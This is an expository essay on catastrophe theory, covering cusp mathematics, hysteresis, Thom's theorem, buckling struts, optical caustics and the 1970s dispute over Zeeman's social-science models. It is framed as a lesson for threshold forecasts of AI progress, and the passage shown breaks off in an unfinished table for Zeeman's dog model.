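# The rise and fall of catastrophe theory, and its warning for threshold models of AI progress

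## What catastrophe theory says and how it spread in the 1970s

Catastrophe theory is a branch of mathematics that classifies the ways smooth changes in causes can produce sudden changes in effects. A "catastrophe" here is a jump from one state to another, as when water boils, and need not be harmful. The French mathematician René Thom developed the theory in the 1960s, and in the following decade the British mathematician Christopher Zeeman and others applied it to heartbeats, embryos, stock markets, wars and prison riots. The theory became famous, but from 1977 mathematicians attacked many of its applications as empty or untestable.

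That dispute also applies to threshold models, in which output changes sharply when an input passes a critical value. Some recent forecasts of AI progress have that form. The arguments of the 1970s produced standards for judging such models, and school calculus is enough to follow most of those arguments.

### A ball in a landscape

*The Catastrophe Machine* (Phillips, 2000) introduces the subject with a ball in a container that has two hollows and tips from side to side. A slight tilt shifts the ball slightly within its hollow. Further tilting makes the hollow shallower, until a tiny additional tilt removes the ridge that held the ball. The ball then rolls across to the other side, moving farther than it did during all the earlier tilting.

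The position of the ball is the state variable, x, the quantity whose sudden change the model is meant to explain. The tilt is a control variable, a slowly changing cause that sets which positions are possible. The potential, V, is the height of the floor at each position and tilt. It is a function of the state and control variables, and the system moves to minimise it. An equilibrium is a value of x at which the slope of V is zero. The bottom of a hollow is a stable equilibrium, because a ball nudged away from it rolls back, and the top of a ridge is an unstable one.

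A gradient system always moves straight down the slope of a potential. Catastrophe theory deals with gradient systems that settle much faster than their controls change. In physical terms, Poston and Woodcock explain in *Zeeman's Catastrophe Machine*, the system must lose energy so fast that one can safely ignore its motion on the way to rest. Such a system spends nearly all its time at the bottom of a hollow in the potential and changes suddenly when that hollow disappears.

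The simplest way for a hollow to disappear needs one control, a, as in V = x³/3 − ax, whose slope is x² − a. While a is positive, V has a minimum at x = √a and a maximum at x = −√a. The two approach each other as a falls towards zero and meet at a = 0. When a is negative, there is no equilibrium. This is the fold, in which a stable state meets an unstable one and both vanish. The formula does not determine where the system goes next, since it describes only the neighbourhood of the meeting point.

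### The cusp, worked through

With a second control, b, the landscape can hold two hollows, and the ball has somewhere to land. Zeeman (1976), in *Catastrophe Theory*, an article for the magazine *Scientific American*, gives the potential as

V = x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax.

Its slope is x³ − bx − a, so the equilibria are the solutions of

x³ − bx = a.

If b is zero or negative, x³ − bx rises steadily with x. Each value of a then has exactly one equilibrium, and x changes smoothly as a changes. If b is positive, the graph rises, dips and rises again, and each value of a between the top and bottom of the dip has three equilibria. The outer two are minima of V and the middle one is a maximum.

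A minimum and the maximum meet where the graph turns, that is, where 3x² = b and so x = ±√(b/3). Putting these values back into the equilibrium equation gives a = ∓(2b/3)√(b/3), and squaring gets rid of the root:

4b³ = 27a².

This curve is the bifurcation set, the control values at which the number of equilibria changes. In the plane of a and b, it is a wedge with a sharp point at the origin, and the cusp catastrophe is named after that point. The edges of the wedge lie at a = ±0.25 when b = 0.75, at ±2 when b = 3, and at ±16 when b = 12.

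Now hold b at 3 and move only a. The equilibria are as follows.

| a | Left minimum | Maximum | Right minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | none | none |
| −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1.88 | 0.35 | 1.53 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 1 | −1.53 | −0.35 | 1.88 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | none | none | 2.10 |

If a increases slowly from −3, the state rises gradually from −2.10 to −1, which it reaches at a = 2. There the left hollow vanishes. The equilibrium equation becomes (x + 1)²(x − 2) = 0, the only state left to settle in is x = 2, and the system jumps from −1 to 2. If a then decreases, the system does not jump back at a = 2. The state falls gradually to 1.73 at a = 0 and 1 at a = −2, where the right hollow vanishes and the system drops to −2. The two jumps happen at values of a four units apart, an effect called hysteresis. Between those values, predicting x requires knowing where the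 system came from as well as a and b.

Zeeman calls *a* the normal factor, because it pushes the state up or down, and *b* the splitting factor, because it determines whether the response is smooth or divided into two branches. Statisticians who later fitted the model to data called them asymmetry and bifurcation. Signs and letters also vary, though the geometry is the same. Robbin (2013), in *Thom's Catastrophe Theory and Zeeman's model of the Stock Market*, writes the equation as u³ + au + b = 0, so *a* is the splitting factor and two branches appear when it is negative.

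### When does the jump come?

The worked example assumed that the ball stays in its hollow until the hollow disappears, but the mathematics does not require this. Rosser (2003) points out in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* that when a system has several equilibria, the modeller has to add a rule for how it moves between them.

Under the delay rule, a ball stays in its minimum until that minimum vanishes, while under Maxwell's convention it moves at once to the lowest minimum. At b = 3 and a = 1, the left hollow bottoms out at V = −0.61, the ridge is at 0.17 and the right hollow bottoms out at −4.06. Under the delay rule, a ball on the left stays there because it cannot cross the ridge. Under Maxwell's convention, it already jumped from −1.73 to 1.73 at a = 0, when the two hollows were equally deep. The return jump happens at the same value of a, so there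 is no hysteresis.

Which rule fits depends on how much the surroundings disturb the system. At a = 1 the ridge stands 0.78 above the left hollow and 4.23 above the right one, so medium-sized jolts would soon knock a ball out of the left hollow but hardly ever knock it back. Water can follow either rule. In Zeeman's model of boiling, temperature and pressure are the controls and density is the state. Water ordinarily boils and condenses at the same temperature and pressure, as Maxwell's convention requires, which Zeeman attributes to averaging over a great many particles. But with care, an experimenter can heat liquid water well past its boiling point before it boils, or cool vapour below its dew point before it condenses. Physicists used this delay in bubble chambers and cloud chambers to detect subatomic particles.

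Physicists can choose the rule by measurement. In a model of public opinion or a market, nobody can measure the height of the ridge, and a modeller who has not chosen the rule beforehand can explain an early jump as easily as a late one.

### Five signs of a cusp

Nobody can write down the potential V of a frightened animal or an angry crowd, so Zeeman listed five features that an observer can look for without knowing it. The numbers below come from the example with b = 3 and the delay rule.

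- Bimodality: two separate states are common and those between them are rare. At a = 0 a system may sit near −1.73 or near 1.73.
- Sudden jumps: a small step in a past 2 carries x from −1 to 2.
- Hysteresis: the jump up comes at a = 2 and the return at a = −2.
- An inaccessible middle: no setting of a makes any value of x between −1 and 1 stable.
- Divergence: two systems that start almost alike end far apart. Set b to −3 and give one system a = 0.01 and the other a = −0.01. Their states differ by less than 0.01. Raise b slowly to 3 without touching a, and one system ends near 1.73 and the other near −1.73.

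Rosser notes that the first four occur even with a single control, and that the splitting factor adds divergence. In the example, too, the first four appear while b stays constant.

Zeeman advised anyone who finds one of the five features to look for the other four, and he called a process that shows more than one a candidate for description as a cusp. This is a sensible way to search because the five occur together in the model, so an observer who has seen a jump knows what else to check, and each check can fail. A jump alone is weak evidence for a cusp, since many mechanisms produce jumps. Hysteresis and divergence are stronger evidence because fewer rival explanations predict them. Even when a process shows more than one feature, the cusp description still has to be tested.

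### A steep curve is not a cusp

The most common alternative is a smooth but very steep S-shaped curve. One example is x = 1/(1 + e^(−k(a − c))) with k = 100. As a goes from 0.05 below c to 0.05 above it, x rises from 0.007 to 0.993, which looks like a jump on a graph of ordinary scale.

Yet each input has exactly one state, regardless of what came before. If the input is lowered again, x retraces the same curve, so a small reversal of the cause undoes the whole effect. With a cusp, a small reversal is not enough. In the example, a would have to go from 2 back to −2. For anyone who hopes to reverse a change, this difference matters more than how sharp the change was.

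Steep curves also show some of the five signs. Suppose c = 0.5 and the inputs in a data set are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Only about 4 per cent of the observations will then have x between 0.1 and 0.9, so a histogram will show two tall peaks and a nearly empty middle, even though the system does not have two stable states. To tell a steep curve from a cusp, a modeller has to reverse the control, or approach the same control value from both sides and hold it there. This test does not work under Maxwell's convention, because the cusp then has no hysteresis either.

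The cusp formula can also produce steep curves without jumps. When b is negative, the slope of x against a at the centre is 1/|b|, so b = −0.01 gives a slope of 100, but each input still has only one state. Jumps are possible only when b is positive, and an observer cannot tell from a sharp rise alone whether b is positive or negative.

### Thom's theorem

Thom's theorem explains why the cusp might describe the behavior of a dog or a beam. It concerns families of potentials, with one potential for each setting of the controls. A typical family with at most four controls has only seven kinds of local catastrophe, up to smooth changes of coordinates, and the cusp is one of them. Zeeman's article lists all seven with their normal forms. A normal form is the simplest polynomial that represents every system with the same local catastrophe.

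| Catastrophe | Controls | State variables | Normal form of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 1 | 1 | x³/3 − ax |
| Cusp | 2 | 1 | x⁴/4 − ax − bx²/2 |
| Swallowtail | 3 | 1 | x⁵/5 − ax − bx²/2 − cx³/3 |
| Butterfly | 4 | 1 | x⁶/6 − ax − bx²/2 − cx³/3 − dx⁴/4 |
| Hyperbolic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ + y³ + ax + by + cxy |
| Elliptic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ − xy² + ax + by + cx² + cy² |
| Parabolic umbilic | 4 | 2 | x²y + y⁴ + ax + by + cx² + dy² |

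In the theorem, "typical" has an exact meaning, which Robbin spells out for two controls. Any family has typical families as close to it as one likes, and a small enough disturbance of a typical family leaves its catastrophes unchanged in kind. The symmetric family x⁴/4 − bx²/2, which omits the control a, is not typical, because the slightest tilt changes the kind of catastrophe it has. "Local" means near one equilibrium and one setting of the controls, so the theorem does not cover the landscape as a whole. "Up to smooth changes of coordinates" means that one may smoothly stretch and bend the control axes, smoothly relabel the states, and raise or lower the entire landscape by an amount that depends only on the controls.

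The freedom to change coordinates makes the theorem very general but limits what it can be used to predict. The values −1, 2 and ±2 in the worked example belong only to the normal form. A real system shares the arrangement of two fold lines that meet at a point, with two stable states between the lines and one outside them. The theorem alone is not enough to work out the load at which a beam will snap, or which measurable quantities are the controls.

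Surprisingly, the number of state variables does not matter. In Robbin's version, a system with two controls and any number of state variables reduces near a cusp to a single variable that behaves as in the formula, while the others enter only as squares and add no complications. Zeeman was thinking of the brain, where x might stand for the joint state of billions of neurons, and two controls would still produce nothing more complicated than folds and cusps. The list grows to eleven types with five controls and, according to Rosser, becomes infinite beyond five.

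Zeeman also concluded, much more broadly, that a catastrophe must describe any process in which a continuously changing force has an abruptly changing effect. The theorem supports this only under certain conditions, chiefly that the system minimises a potential. Zeeman partly conceded this in the same article, noting that some brain activity, such as the alpha rhythm, repeats in cycles instead of settling to rest, and that mathematicians did not yet know the rules for jumps between cycles.

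### A machine of cardboard and rubber bands

Zeeman built a toy that demonstrates all this. A cardboard disk turns on a pin that fixes its centre to a board. Two rubber bands, each about as long as the disk is wide, are attached to the disk at one point near the rim. The other end of one band is pinned to the board outside the disk. The experimenter holds the loose end of the second band and moves it around on the opposite side of the disk.

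The two coordinates of the hand-held end are the controls, the angle of the disk is the state, and the potential is the elastic energy in the bands. Over most of the board the disk turns smoothly as the hand moves, but in one region it suddenly swings from one side to the other. The points where it swings form a diamond whose four corners are cusps. When the hand carries the band's end from left to right across the corner nearest the disk, the disk jumps at the right-hand edge. On the way back, it jumps only at the left-hand edge. The disk follows the delay rule because friction holds it at a minimum of energy until that minimum disappears.

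Robbin admits to having no good formula for the energy of the bands, and explains why one is not needed. If one guess at the formula can be gradually blended into another, and every blend along the way is typical, the two guesses give the same picture up to a smooth change of coordinates. Here the theorem gives the shape of the behaviour without the exact law, as its admirers wanted. But the machine also clearly meets the theorem's conditions, because it has an energy and friction, and its two controls are the position of somebody's hand.

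### From Whitney to *Scientific American*

Much of this mathematics is older than its name. Rosser traces the study of such singular points back to Christiaan Huygens's work on light in 1654 and, more systematically, to Henri Poincaré's work on differential equations in the 1880s. In 1955 the American mathematician Hassler Whitney studied smooth maps from one plane surface to another and showed that only two kinds of singularity survive a small disturbance, the fold and the cusp. In the ball example, the equilibria form a pleated surface when x is plotted above the plane of a and b. Projecting that surface straight down onto the plane gives a map of the kind Whitney studied, and states vanish where the surface folds over. Rosser thinks one can regard Whitney as the theory's real inventor.

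Thom came to catastrophe theory through optics and biology. He had won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 1958 for work in topology, the study of shapes under continuous deformation. According to Papadopoulos (2022), in *René Thom*, he borrowed a spherical mirror and a prism from a physicist in Strasbourg in 1959–60 and watched how caustics, the bright curves of focused light, changed as he moved the apparatus. He had not foreseen some of the shapes, and he needed two or three years to understand them. Zeeman's 1961 paper "Topology of the brain" persuaded him that mathematics could model living things, and in a museum in Bonn he recognised familiar singularities in the folds of plaster models of a frog embryo.

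Thom's book *Stabilité structurelle et morphogénèse* ("Structural stability and morphogenesis") appeared in 1972. About half of it deals with embryology, and in the preamble Thom placed it in the tradition of a dead discipline, natural philosophy. Ian Stewart (2016) explains in *Sir Erik Christopher Zeeman FRS* that biologists did not know the exact equations of the processes they studied, so any deduction from one particular set of equations was open to question. Thom wanted to find the features that many different equations share. If a conclusion holds for nearly every potential, it does not matter that the true one is unknown. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it does not show that the process has a potential.

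Thom used the word "catastrophe", and Zeeman coined the name "catastrophe theory". Zeeman had founded the mathematics department at the University of Warwick and was by all accounts a superb lecturer; Phillips writes that he "played St. Paul to Thom's Messiah". In 1970, when Thom's book was still only a rumour, Zeeman gave the first lecture course on the subject. Stewart, who attended as a doctoral student, remembers that it covered everything from rainbows to lemmings. The book's English translation came out in 1975, so many English-speaking readers met the applications before they could read Thom. The favourite applications Zeeman listed for MacTutor's online biography, *Erik Christopher Zeeman*, included buckling, capsizing, anorexia, committee behaviour and drama.

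The press praised the theory lavishly. The American mathematician Stephen Smale opened his critical review of Zeeman's collected papers, Smale (1978), *Book Review*, with examples of this praise, which Knowino's *Erik Christopher Zeeman* reprints. In October 1974 the French weekly *L'Express* announced that the new Newton was French. *Newsweek* made similar comparisons, and a reviewer for the London *Times* could think of only one book to compare with Thom's, Newton's *Principia*. The Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold, who did much to extend the classification, recalled in the preface to his own book on the subject that the *Times* had called the theory the "main intellectual movement of the century". The praise was for the applications as much as the theorem, but only the theorem had a proof, for which the mathematicians Bernard Malgrange and John Mather had supplied the rigorous argument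 in the 1960s.

Zeeman's April 1976 article in *Scientific American* brought catastrophe theory to its widest scientific readership. It opens with a dog torn between rage and fear, then moves on to quarrels, self-pity, war and the stock market, and later to boiling water and buckling beams. Zeeman argued that calculus had served the sciences of smooth change for 300 years, and that catastrophe theory might now do the same for biology and the social sciences, giving these "inexact" sciences a mathematical language of their own.

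The most ambitious example in the article uses the butterfly, the catastrophe with four controls, which can have a third stable state between the other two. Zeeman and the psychotherapist J. Hevesi applied it to anorexia nervosa, with fasting and gorging as the two extreme states. The four controls were hunger, abnormal attitudes to food, loss of self-control and reassurance. Hevesi gave patients reassurance while they were in a trance, which was supposed to open a middle state from which they could return to normal eating. Zeeman reported that in a survey of 1,000 patients, only Hevesi's patients said they had been completely cured. Even taken at face value, this is evidence for the therapy but only weak evidence for the butterfly model, since reassurance could help patients for reasons unrelated to the model.

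Zeeman was more careful about this than his later reputation suggests. He wrote that his models described animal and human behaviour but did not yet explain it. As a possible explanation, he proposed that moods are stable states of networks in the brain, but he called this mechanism hypothetical. He said that most of his own work was in the human sciences, and he looked forward to seeing the models tested by experiment in the coming decade: "Only then can we judge the true worth of the method."

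## Buckling beams and focused light, where the theory works

Physicists could apply catastrophe theory to some problems without waiting for the experiments that Zeeman hoped for. Engineers already knew the energy of a bent beam, and opticians knew which quantity a light ray makes stationary. In both fields, physicists can derive the catastrophe from established laws, calculate numbers and compare them with measurements. They can also check the conditions of Thom's theorem, so these examples are useful for explaining what the theorem requires.

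### A strut that snaps

If you squeeze a strip of cardboard lengthwise between two fingers, it bows up or down. If you press down on an upward bow, the strip gives a little, then suddenly snaps downward. Zeeman traces the example to Leonhard Euler's eighteenth-century work and treats the compression as the splitting factor and the load as the normal factor.

A hinged strut does the same with only one angle. *Morphologies of caustics studied by catastrophe charged-particle optics* (Fraysse, Cours and colleagues, 2025) uses it to introduce the theory to physicists. Two rigid rods, each of length 1, meet at a hinge, where a spring of stiffness m resists bending. A compression P pushes the outer ends towards each other, and a side load L presses down on the hinge. The state variable is t, the angle in radians by which each rod rises above the horizontal. The controls are P and L.

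Mechanics supplies every term of the potential. The spring bends through an angle of 2t and stores an energy of 2mt². The outer ends move closer by 2(1 − cos t), so the compression gives up 2P(1 − cos t). The hinge stands at a height of sin t, and raising it against the load costs L sin t. Therefore

V = 2mt² − 2P(1 − cos t) + L sin t.

For small angles, 1 − cos t is close to t²/2 − t⁴/24 and sin t is close to t, which gives

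V ≈ (P/12)t⁴ − (P − 2m)t² + Lt.

Without the side load, V has a single minimum at t = 0 while P is below 2m, and the strut stays straight. When P passes 2m, the straight position becomes a maximum with a minimum on either side of it, so the strut buckles.

Now put the load back. At an equilibrium the slope of V is zero, so

(P/3)t³ − 2(P − 2m)t + L = 0.

This is the cusp equation x³ − bx = a, with b = 6(P − 2m)/P and a = −3L/P. The raised position disappears when it meets the maximum, which happens where the second derivative of V is also zero, at t = √(2(P − 2m)/P). Putting that angle back into the equation gives the load at which the strut snaps:

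L = (4/3)(P − 2m)√(2(P − 2m)/P).

Close to buckling, the P under the root hardly changes, so the snap load grows as (P − 2m)^(3/2). For m = 1 and P = 2.2, the formula gives a snap load of about 0.11, while the full potential, without the small-angle approximation, gives about 0.13. The table compares the two for m = 1, and P − 2 doubles with each row.

| Compression P | Snap load, small-angle formula | Snap load, full potential |
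|---|---|---|
| 2.025 | 0.0052 | 0.0053 |
| 2.05 | 0.0147 | 0.0151 |
| 2.1 | 0.0411 | 0.0434 |
| 2.2 | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| 2.4 | 0.308 | 0.384 |

An exponent of 3/2 means that doubling the excess should multiply the load by 2.83. From bottom to top, the factors in the last column are 3.03, 2.92, 2.87 and 2.85, so they approach 2.83 as the strut gets closer to buckling. Anyone with a spring, two rods and some weights can run this test. The stiffness m comes from a separate measurement of the spring, so there is no constant to adjust afterwards. A measured exponent of 1 or 2 would refute the model.

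Near the point where the two fold lines meet, the gap between them grows as the 3/2 power of the distance from that point. Smooth changes of coordinates can stretch and bend the lines but leave this exponent unchanged, so every typical cusp shares it. The size of the load also depends on the factor in front of the power, which comes from the mechanics of this particular strut and can't be derived from a general theorem about cusps.

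No real strut is perfectly straight. Suppose the spring rests with each rod raised by 0.01 radians, about half a degree. The spring's energy becomes 2m(t − 0.01)², and for m = 1 this adds −0.04t to the potential, just as an upward pull of 0.04 would. At P = 2.2 the small-angle snap load rises from 0.114 to 0.154, while the strut jumps back up at a pull of 0.074 instead of 0.114. The whole cusp has shifted by 0.04, but the distance between the two jumps is unchanged, so an experimenter should measure that distance.

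An ideal strut can buckle equally well up or down as the compression passes 2m, and the flaw destroys this symmetry. But the cusp survives, because its second control already allows for a tilt. Mathematicians call this survival under small disturbances structural stability, and it is a large part of what Thom's theorem guarantees when its conditions hold.

### Bright curves on a cup of coffee

Sunlight reflected off the inside of a cup often forms a bright curve with a sharp point on the surface of the coffee. Such curves, called caustics, form where light rays are concentrated. Thom had studied them in Strasbourg. The moving bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool are also caustics.

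In optics, the potential is the light's travel time. By Fermat's principle, a ray between two points follows a path whose travel time is stationary, meaning that a tiny change of path doesn't change the time to first order. The state variables are the coordinates of the point where the ray leaves the lens or mirror, and the controls are the coordinates of the point where it arrives. Each equilibrium is then an actual ray. At a caustic, such as the bright curve on the surface of coffee, two rays merge and vanish, so there are more rays on one side than on the other. The caustic is therefore a visible bifurcation set.

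Fraysse and colleagues work out the potential for a lens. In a flat, two-dimensional version, with u as the height at which a ray crosses the lens, it has the form

V = W(u) + cu² + du.

Here d is the observer's distance from the axis, c is the observer's distance from the focus, and W describes the lens's flaws. In a perfect lens W is zero. At the focus c and d are zero as well, so V is the same for every ray and all the rays meet at one point. The slightest flaw spoils this arrangement. If W is proportional to u⁴, as in ordinary spherical aberration, V has the same three powers of u as the strut's potential. The focus then opens into a cusp, and near its tip the width of the caustic grows as the 3/2 power of the distance from the focus, which is the same law as for the strut's snap load.

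Unlike a strut, which sits in one minimum at a time, light takes all the available paths at once. Zeeman points out that caustics have no dynamic, meaning no process that drives a system towards a minimum, and that maxima count as much as minima. Caustics therefore show no hysteresis, and there is no need to choose between the delay rule and Maxwell's convention.

A stationary caustic has three controls, the three dimensions of space. For three controls, Thom's list allows bright surfaces made of folds, sharp edges made of cusps, and three kinds of isolated point: the swallowtail, the hyperbolic umbilic and the elliptic umbilic. A screen usually cuts the surfaces along smooth curves and the edges at single points, so the pattern on it consists of smooth curves and sharp points.

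### What Michael Berry predicted

Michael Berry, a physicist at the University of Bristol, used the classification to develop a theory of waves. In *Catastrophes and Waves*, he recalls that by 1974 he had studied individual caustics in quantum scattering and electron microscopy, and had a vague idea that the shape of a caustic controls the wave pattern around it. He found Thom's book mysterious and relied on an unpublished explanation by Zeeman. He took from it a list of the shapes that survive disturbance and so occur in nature, without the deliberate symmetry that a good lens needs.

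If light consisted only of rays, a caustic would be infinitely bright. Real waves interfere, which limits the brightness and adds a pattern of fringes. The pattern comes from adding up waves with phase kV, where k is inversely proportional to the wavelength. For a fold, the phase is k(x³/3 − ax). Substituting x = s/k^(1/3) turns this into s³/3 − (k^(2/3)a)s. The pattern depends on k and a only through k^(2/3)a, so the spacing of the fringes grows as the 2/3 power of the wavelength. The same substitution shows that the peak brightness grows as k^(1/3).

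Away from caustics, the spacing of fringes is proportional to the wavelength. Near a caustic it is proportional to a 2/3 power of the wavelength, which is much larger for short waves, so the fringes there are unusually wide. Berry (2023), in *The singularities of light*, gives this as the reason people can see wave effects in the sky without instruments, as the extra bands that accompany some rainbows. The astronomer George Airy did the calculation for the fold in 1838, and Pearcey treated the cusp in 1946. Berry and his colleagues later treated the higher catastrophes.

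In *The elliptic umbilic diffraction catastrophe*, Berry, Nye and Wright (1979) studied one of the three special points, the elliptic umbilic. They made a triangular lens that produced it and analysed the wave pattern around it. Using this work as its example, *Topology, Geometry, and Stability* (2015) notes that the most important results came from optics, with catastrophe theory presented in parallel.

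That criticism is fair, and earlier work supports it. Long before Thom's book, Longuet Higgins (1960) had worked out that an observer sees a bright flash, a "twinkle", when two images of a light on moving water merge and vanish. This is an example of what catastrophe theory calls a fold. Optics could evidently handle particular caustics without the theorem, but the theorem showed that the list of stable shapes is complete. A physicist who sees a caustic in an irregular piece of glass therefore knows what it can be before calculating anything.

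Berry also made a prediction about the moments of random waves, such as starlight that has passed through turbulent air. Moments are averages of powers of the brightness, so the third moment is the average of the brightness cubed. When a randomly corrugated surface scatters waves, either folds or cusps can dominate the moments.

- A fold has a peak brightness of order k^(1/3) and fills a share of space of order k^(−2/3). It therefore contributes k^(m/3 − 2/3) to the mth moment.
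- A cusp is brighter, of order k^(1/2), but rarer, with a share of order k^(−5/4). It contributes k^(m/2 − 5/4).

For the third moment, the exponent is 1/3 for folds and 1/4 for cusps, so folds dominate. For the fourth, it is 2/3 for folds and 3/4 for cusps, so cusps dominate. These "twinkling exponents" do not depend on the details of the surface. Marston and Williams (1995) set up a test with underwater sound, scattering it from a single rough, corrugated piece of Styrofoam at frequencies from 95 to 400 kilohertz. They compared the growth of the moments with Berry's exponents, which imply that over that range the third moment should grow by a factor of about 1.6 and the fourth by about 2.9. Few models of human behaviour from the 1970s produced numerical predictions that an experiment could contradict so directly.

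Later work studied the same shapes in beams of matter. *Gravitational caustics in an atom laser* presents direct images of caustics in a beam of ultracold atoms, including a half-ring caustic that would not exist without gravity. Fraysse and colleagues apply the classification to electron and ion microscopes. From the shapes of the caustics, they derive relations between the numbers that describe a lens's flaws. The particles' complicated paths had hidden these relations, which the researchers expect to provide a fast way to measure the flaws.

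### What changes when nobody knows the potential

In a 1983 overview for a US Office of Naval Research project, Stewart described two ways of using the theory. Physicists start from an existing mathematical theory and deduce the catastrophe. Social scientists, and many biologists, propose a catastrophe because it resembles what they observe, which left them open to the charge of circular reasoning. The critics largely accepted the theory's use in physics. Rosser notes that even Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann, who led the attack from 1977, allowed that it could work in structural mechanics, where models follow from physical laws. Berry defended the theory in a 1977 letter to *Nature*, *In support of catastrophe theory*. The two sides disagreed about how much of the theorem remains useful when V is unknown.

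The theorem is local, and it gives no size for the neighbourhood it covers. The strut's small-angle formula is 10 per cent too low at P = 2.2 and 20 per cent too low at P = 2.4, but we can tell only because we have the full potential to compare it with. Poston notes in an encyclopaedia entry on the theory that folds and cusps often occur in several places at once, and the local result does not give their number. Zeeman's rubber-band machine, for example, has four cusps.

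Berry answers that, in optics, local forms are still useful as building blocks. He calls caustics "atoms of form", which organise the fine fringes around them and join into large networks like those on the floor of a pool. This works because wave theory also describes the light between the caustics, whereas a model of a crowd has no such theory behind it.

Sussmann and Zahler went much further, arguing that one can fit any surface to a set of points, so a local estimate never verifies a global shape. Rosser replies that this would rule out statistical tests of every nonlinear model, and he is right that the argument goes too far. Still, it is sensible to require that observations cover the region on both sides of the fold lines before using them to support a claim about a whole cusp.

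### Stretched and mixed variables

The strut is an unusually easy case because P and L match the splitting and normal factors almost exactly. The theorem guarantees only that *some* smooth functions of the measured causes act as these factors. Each function may involve both causes, so the cusp may lie anywhere on a graph of the two causes, point in any direction and have a curved centre line. A steady increase in one cause may then cross two fold lines, one or none. The scale of the state variable may also be stretched, so equal steps on a questionnaire need not be equal steps in x.

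Fitting x³ − bx = a directly to measured variables therefore also tests an assumption about the axes, and a poor fit may mean only that the axes are wrong. Poston complains that social scientists did not always appreciate these changes of coordinates when they used the theorem.

Physicists face the same difficulty but can overcome it by calculation. Berry reports that they can "stretch" the standard wave patterns until they closely approximate the real ones, both near a caustic and far from it. They can do this because they know the travel times.

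Stewart had a good answer to the related complaint that something as complex as aggression cannot be a single number. Near a cusp, the theorem itself reduces the many state variables to one, so the modeller need not assume that one is enough. But that reduction requires that only two controls are at work. A physicist can purify copper and hold a wire at a constant temperature, whereas, in Stewart's words, "no one has yet been able to purify a dog". Each influence that an experimenter fails to hold constant is another control, or else noise. Mixing strut tests from the five compressions in the table, without recording each test's compression, would give snap loads from 0.005 to 0.38 and hide the law.

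### Systems that do not roll downhill

With a single state variable, a potential always exists, because one can build it by adding up the rate of change along the line. A system with two variables, x and y, moves straight down the slope of a potential only if a small increase in x changes the speed of y exactly as much as the same increase in y changes the speed of x. Foxes and rabbits fail this condition, because more rabbits lead to more foxes but more foxes lead to fewer rabbits. The two populations can also go round in cycles, which is impossible for a system that always moves downhill.

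Rosser considers this a serious problem for many applications in economics, though he finds some models of exchange and regional trade that do meet the condition. Yves Balasko, an economist who had used the theory himself, concluded that proper applications in the field would be limited. Another economist, Hans-Walter Lorenz, suggested a weaker requirement, that the model have a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases along every path even if the path does not follow the steepest slope. In physics, *Universal topology of exceptional points in nonlinear non-Hermitian systems* also uses such functions, to classify the boundaries between phases of systems out of equilibrium. Rosser accepts that many models meet Lorenz's condition, but a purely qualitative model has no equations to check, so one cannot in general show that it does.

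Poston observes that folds and cusps also occur in systems without a potential. Assuming a potential excludes the alternatives, such as the onset of oscillation or chaos. If a modeller cannot justify that assumption, a cusp is still possible, but they can no longer infer one of the seven catastrophes from a sudden change.

### Time, and the rest of the list

A control has to stay nearly fixed while the system settles, but time keeps passing whether or not the system has settled. Zeeman nevertheless counted time as a control, arguing that processes in space and time need at most four controls, three for position and one for time, so the seven catastrophes would cover them. This causes no problem for the caustics in a swimming pool, because light crosses the water so fast that the pattern is complete at every instant. But a growing embryo may still be responding to conditions from an earlier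 moment. The permitted changes of coordinates can also mix time with position, so two processes with the same catastrophe may go through their stages in different orders.

Rosser credits the mathematician John Guckenheimer with raising the problem of time in 1973, well before the public dispute. Thom replied a decade later that an elementary catastrophe can be embedded in a larger system that includes time. He argued that this poses no difficulty if the larger system is transversal to the catastrophe set, meaning roughly that it cuts cleanly across the set rather than grazing it. Rosser finds this very hard to establish in practice, and denies that models with time as an explicit independent variable are catastrophe theory. Thom's reply shows that a model that includes time can be legitimate, but modellers still have to show that their particular model is.

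Thom's list of seven also leaves out many catastrophes that can occur. For *The Catastrophe Optics of Liquid Drop Lenses*, John Nye (1986) shone light through drops of water on a glass slide and forced some of them into outlines with the symmetry of a square. The caustics of these drops belonged to a catastrophe outside the seven. It has a continuous range of types, unlike the separate types on Thom's list, because it has a modulus, a number that no smooth change of coordinates can remove. Nye could vary this number over its whole range, from −6 to 2, by changing the outline of a drop. Thom's theorem doesn't cover these drops because it applies only to typical families with few controls, and the symmetry made the drops untypical.

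Stewart agreed that the theorem does not describe every kind of discontinuity, and said that people believed otherwise because they had misunderstood popular accounts. But Zeeman's own article in *Scientific American* had made that universal claim, so readers who believed it had understood him correctly. Stewart's better argument is that there are endless nonlinear models, and the theorem picks out a few simple ones that do not depend on a coincidence, so it is reasonable to try those first. Rosser similarly treats the shortness of the list as an objection to universal claims, but not to using the theory where its conditions hold.

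Even where they do hold, a fold's normal form does not determine where a jump ends. In the strut with m = 1 and P = 2.2, the rods have sunk to about 26 degrees above the horizontal when the raised position vanishes, and they come to rest about 48 degrees below the horizontal once friction has stopped the swinging. An engineer can calculate both angles from the full potential before adding the first weight. A modeller who has only a fold and a list of past jumps needs another way to find where a jump will end.

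## Zeeman's models of aggression, war and prison riots

Zeeman had no potential function to calculate from, so he started with a known sudden change and proposed a cusp that would produce it. He gave no data for his models of an angry dog and of a nation close to war, but a study of Gartree, a high-security prison in the English Midlands, used the prison's records.

### A dog that is angry and afraid

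The zoologist Konrad Lorenz thought that rage and fear both influence a dog's aggression, and that an observer can judge its rage by how far it opens its mouth or bares its teeth, and its fear by how far it flattens its ears. Zeeman used rage and fear as his control variables. His state variable was the dog's behaviour, on a scale from retreat through cowering, avoidance and neutrality to growling, snarling and attack.

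A dog that feels only rage will probably attack, and a dog that feels only fear will probably flee. Zeeman held that a dog that feels both will either attack or flee, and that it is least likely to do neither, as it would if the two emotions cancelled out.

Rage and fear are not themselves the normal and splitting factors. Zeeman calls them conflicting factors, because they lie on either side of the cusp. Their difference acts as the normal factor and their sum as the splitting factor. He gave no scale for them, so the one here is invented. Score rage R and fear F from 0 to 10, and let

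a = R − F and b = (R + F)/2 − 4.

In the table, rage stays at 6 and only fear changes. The table gives x, the solution of x³ − bx = a, where positive values mean aggression and negative values mean retreat.

| Fear | x while fear is rising | x while fear is falling |
|---|---|---|
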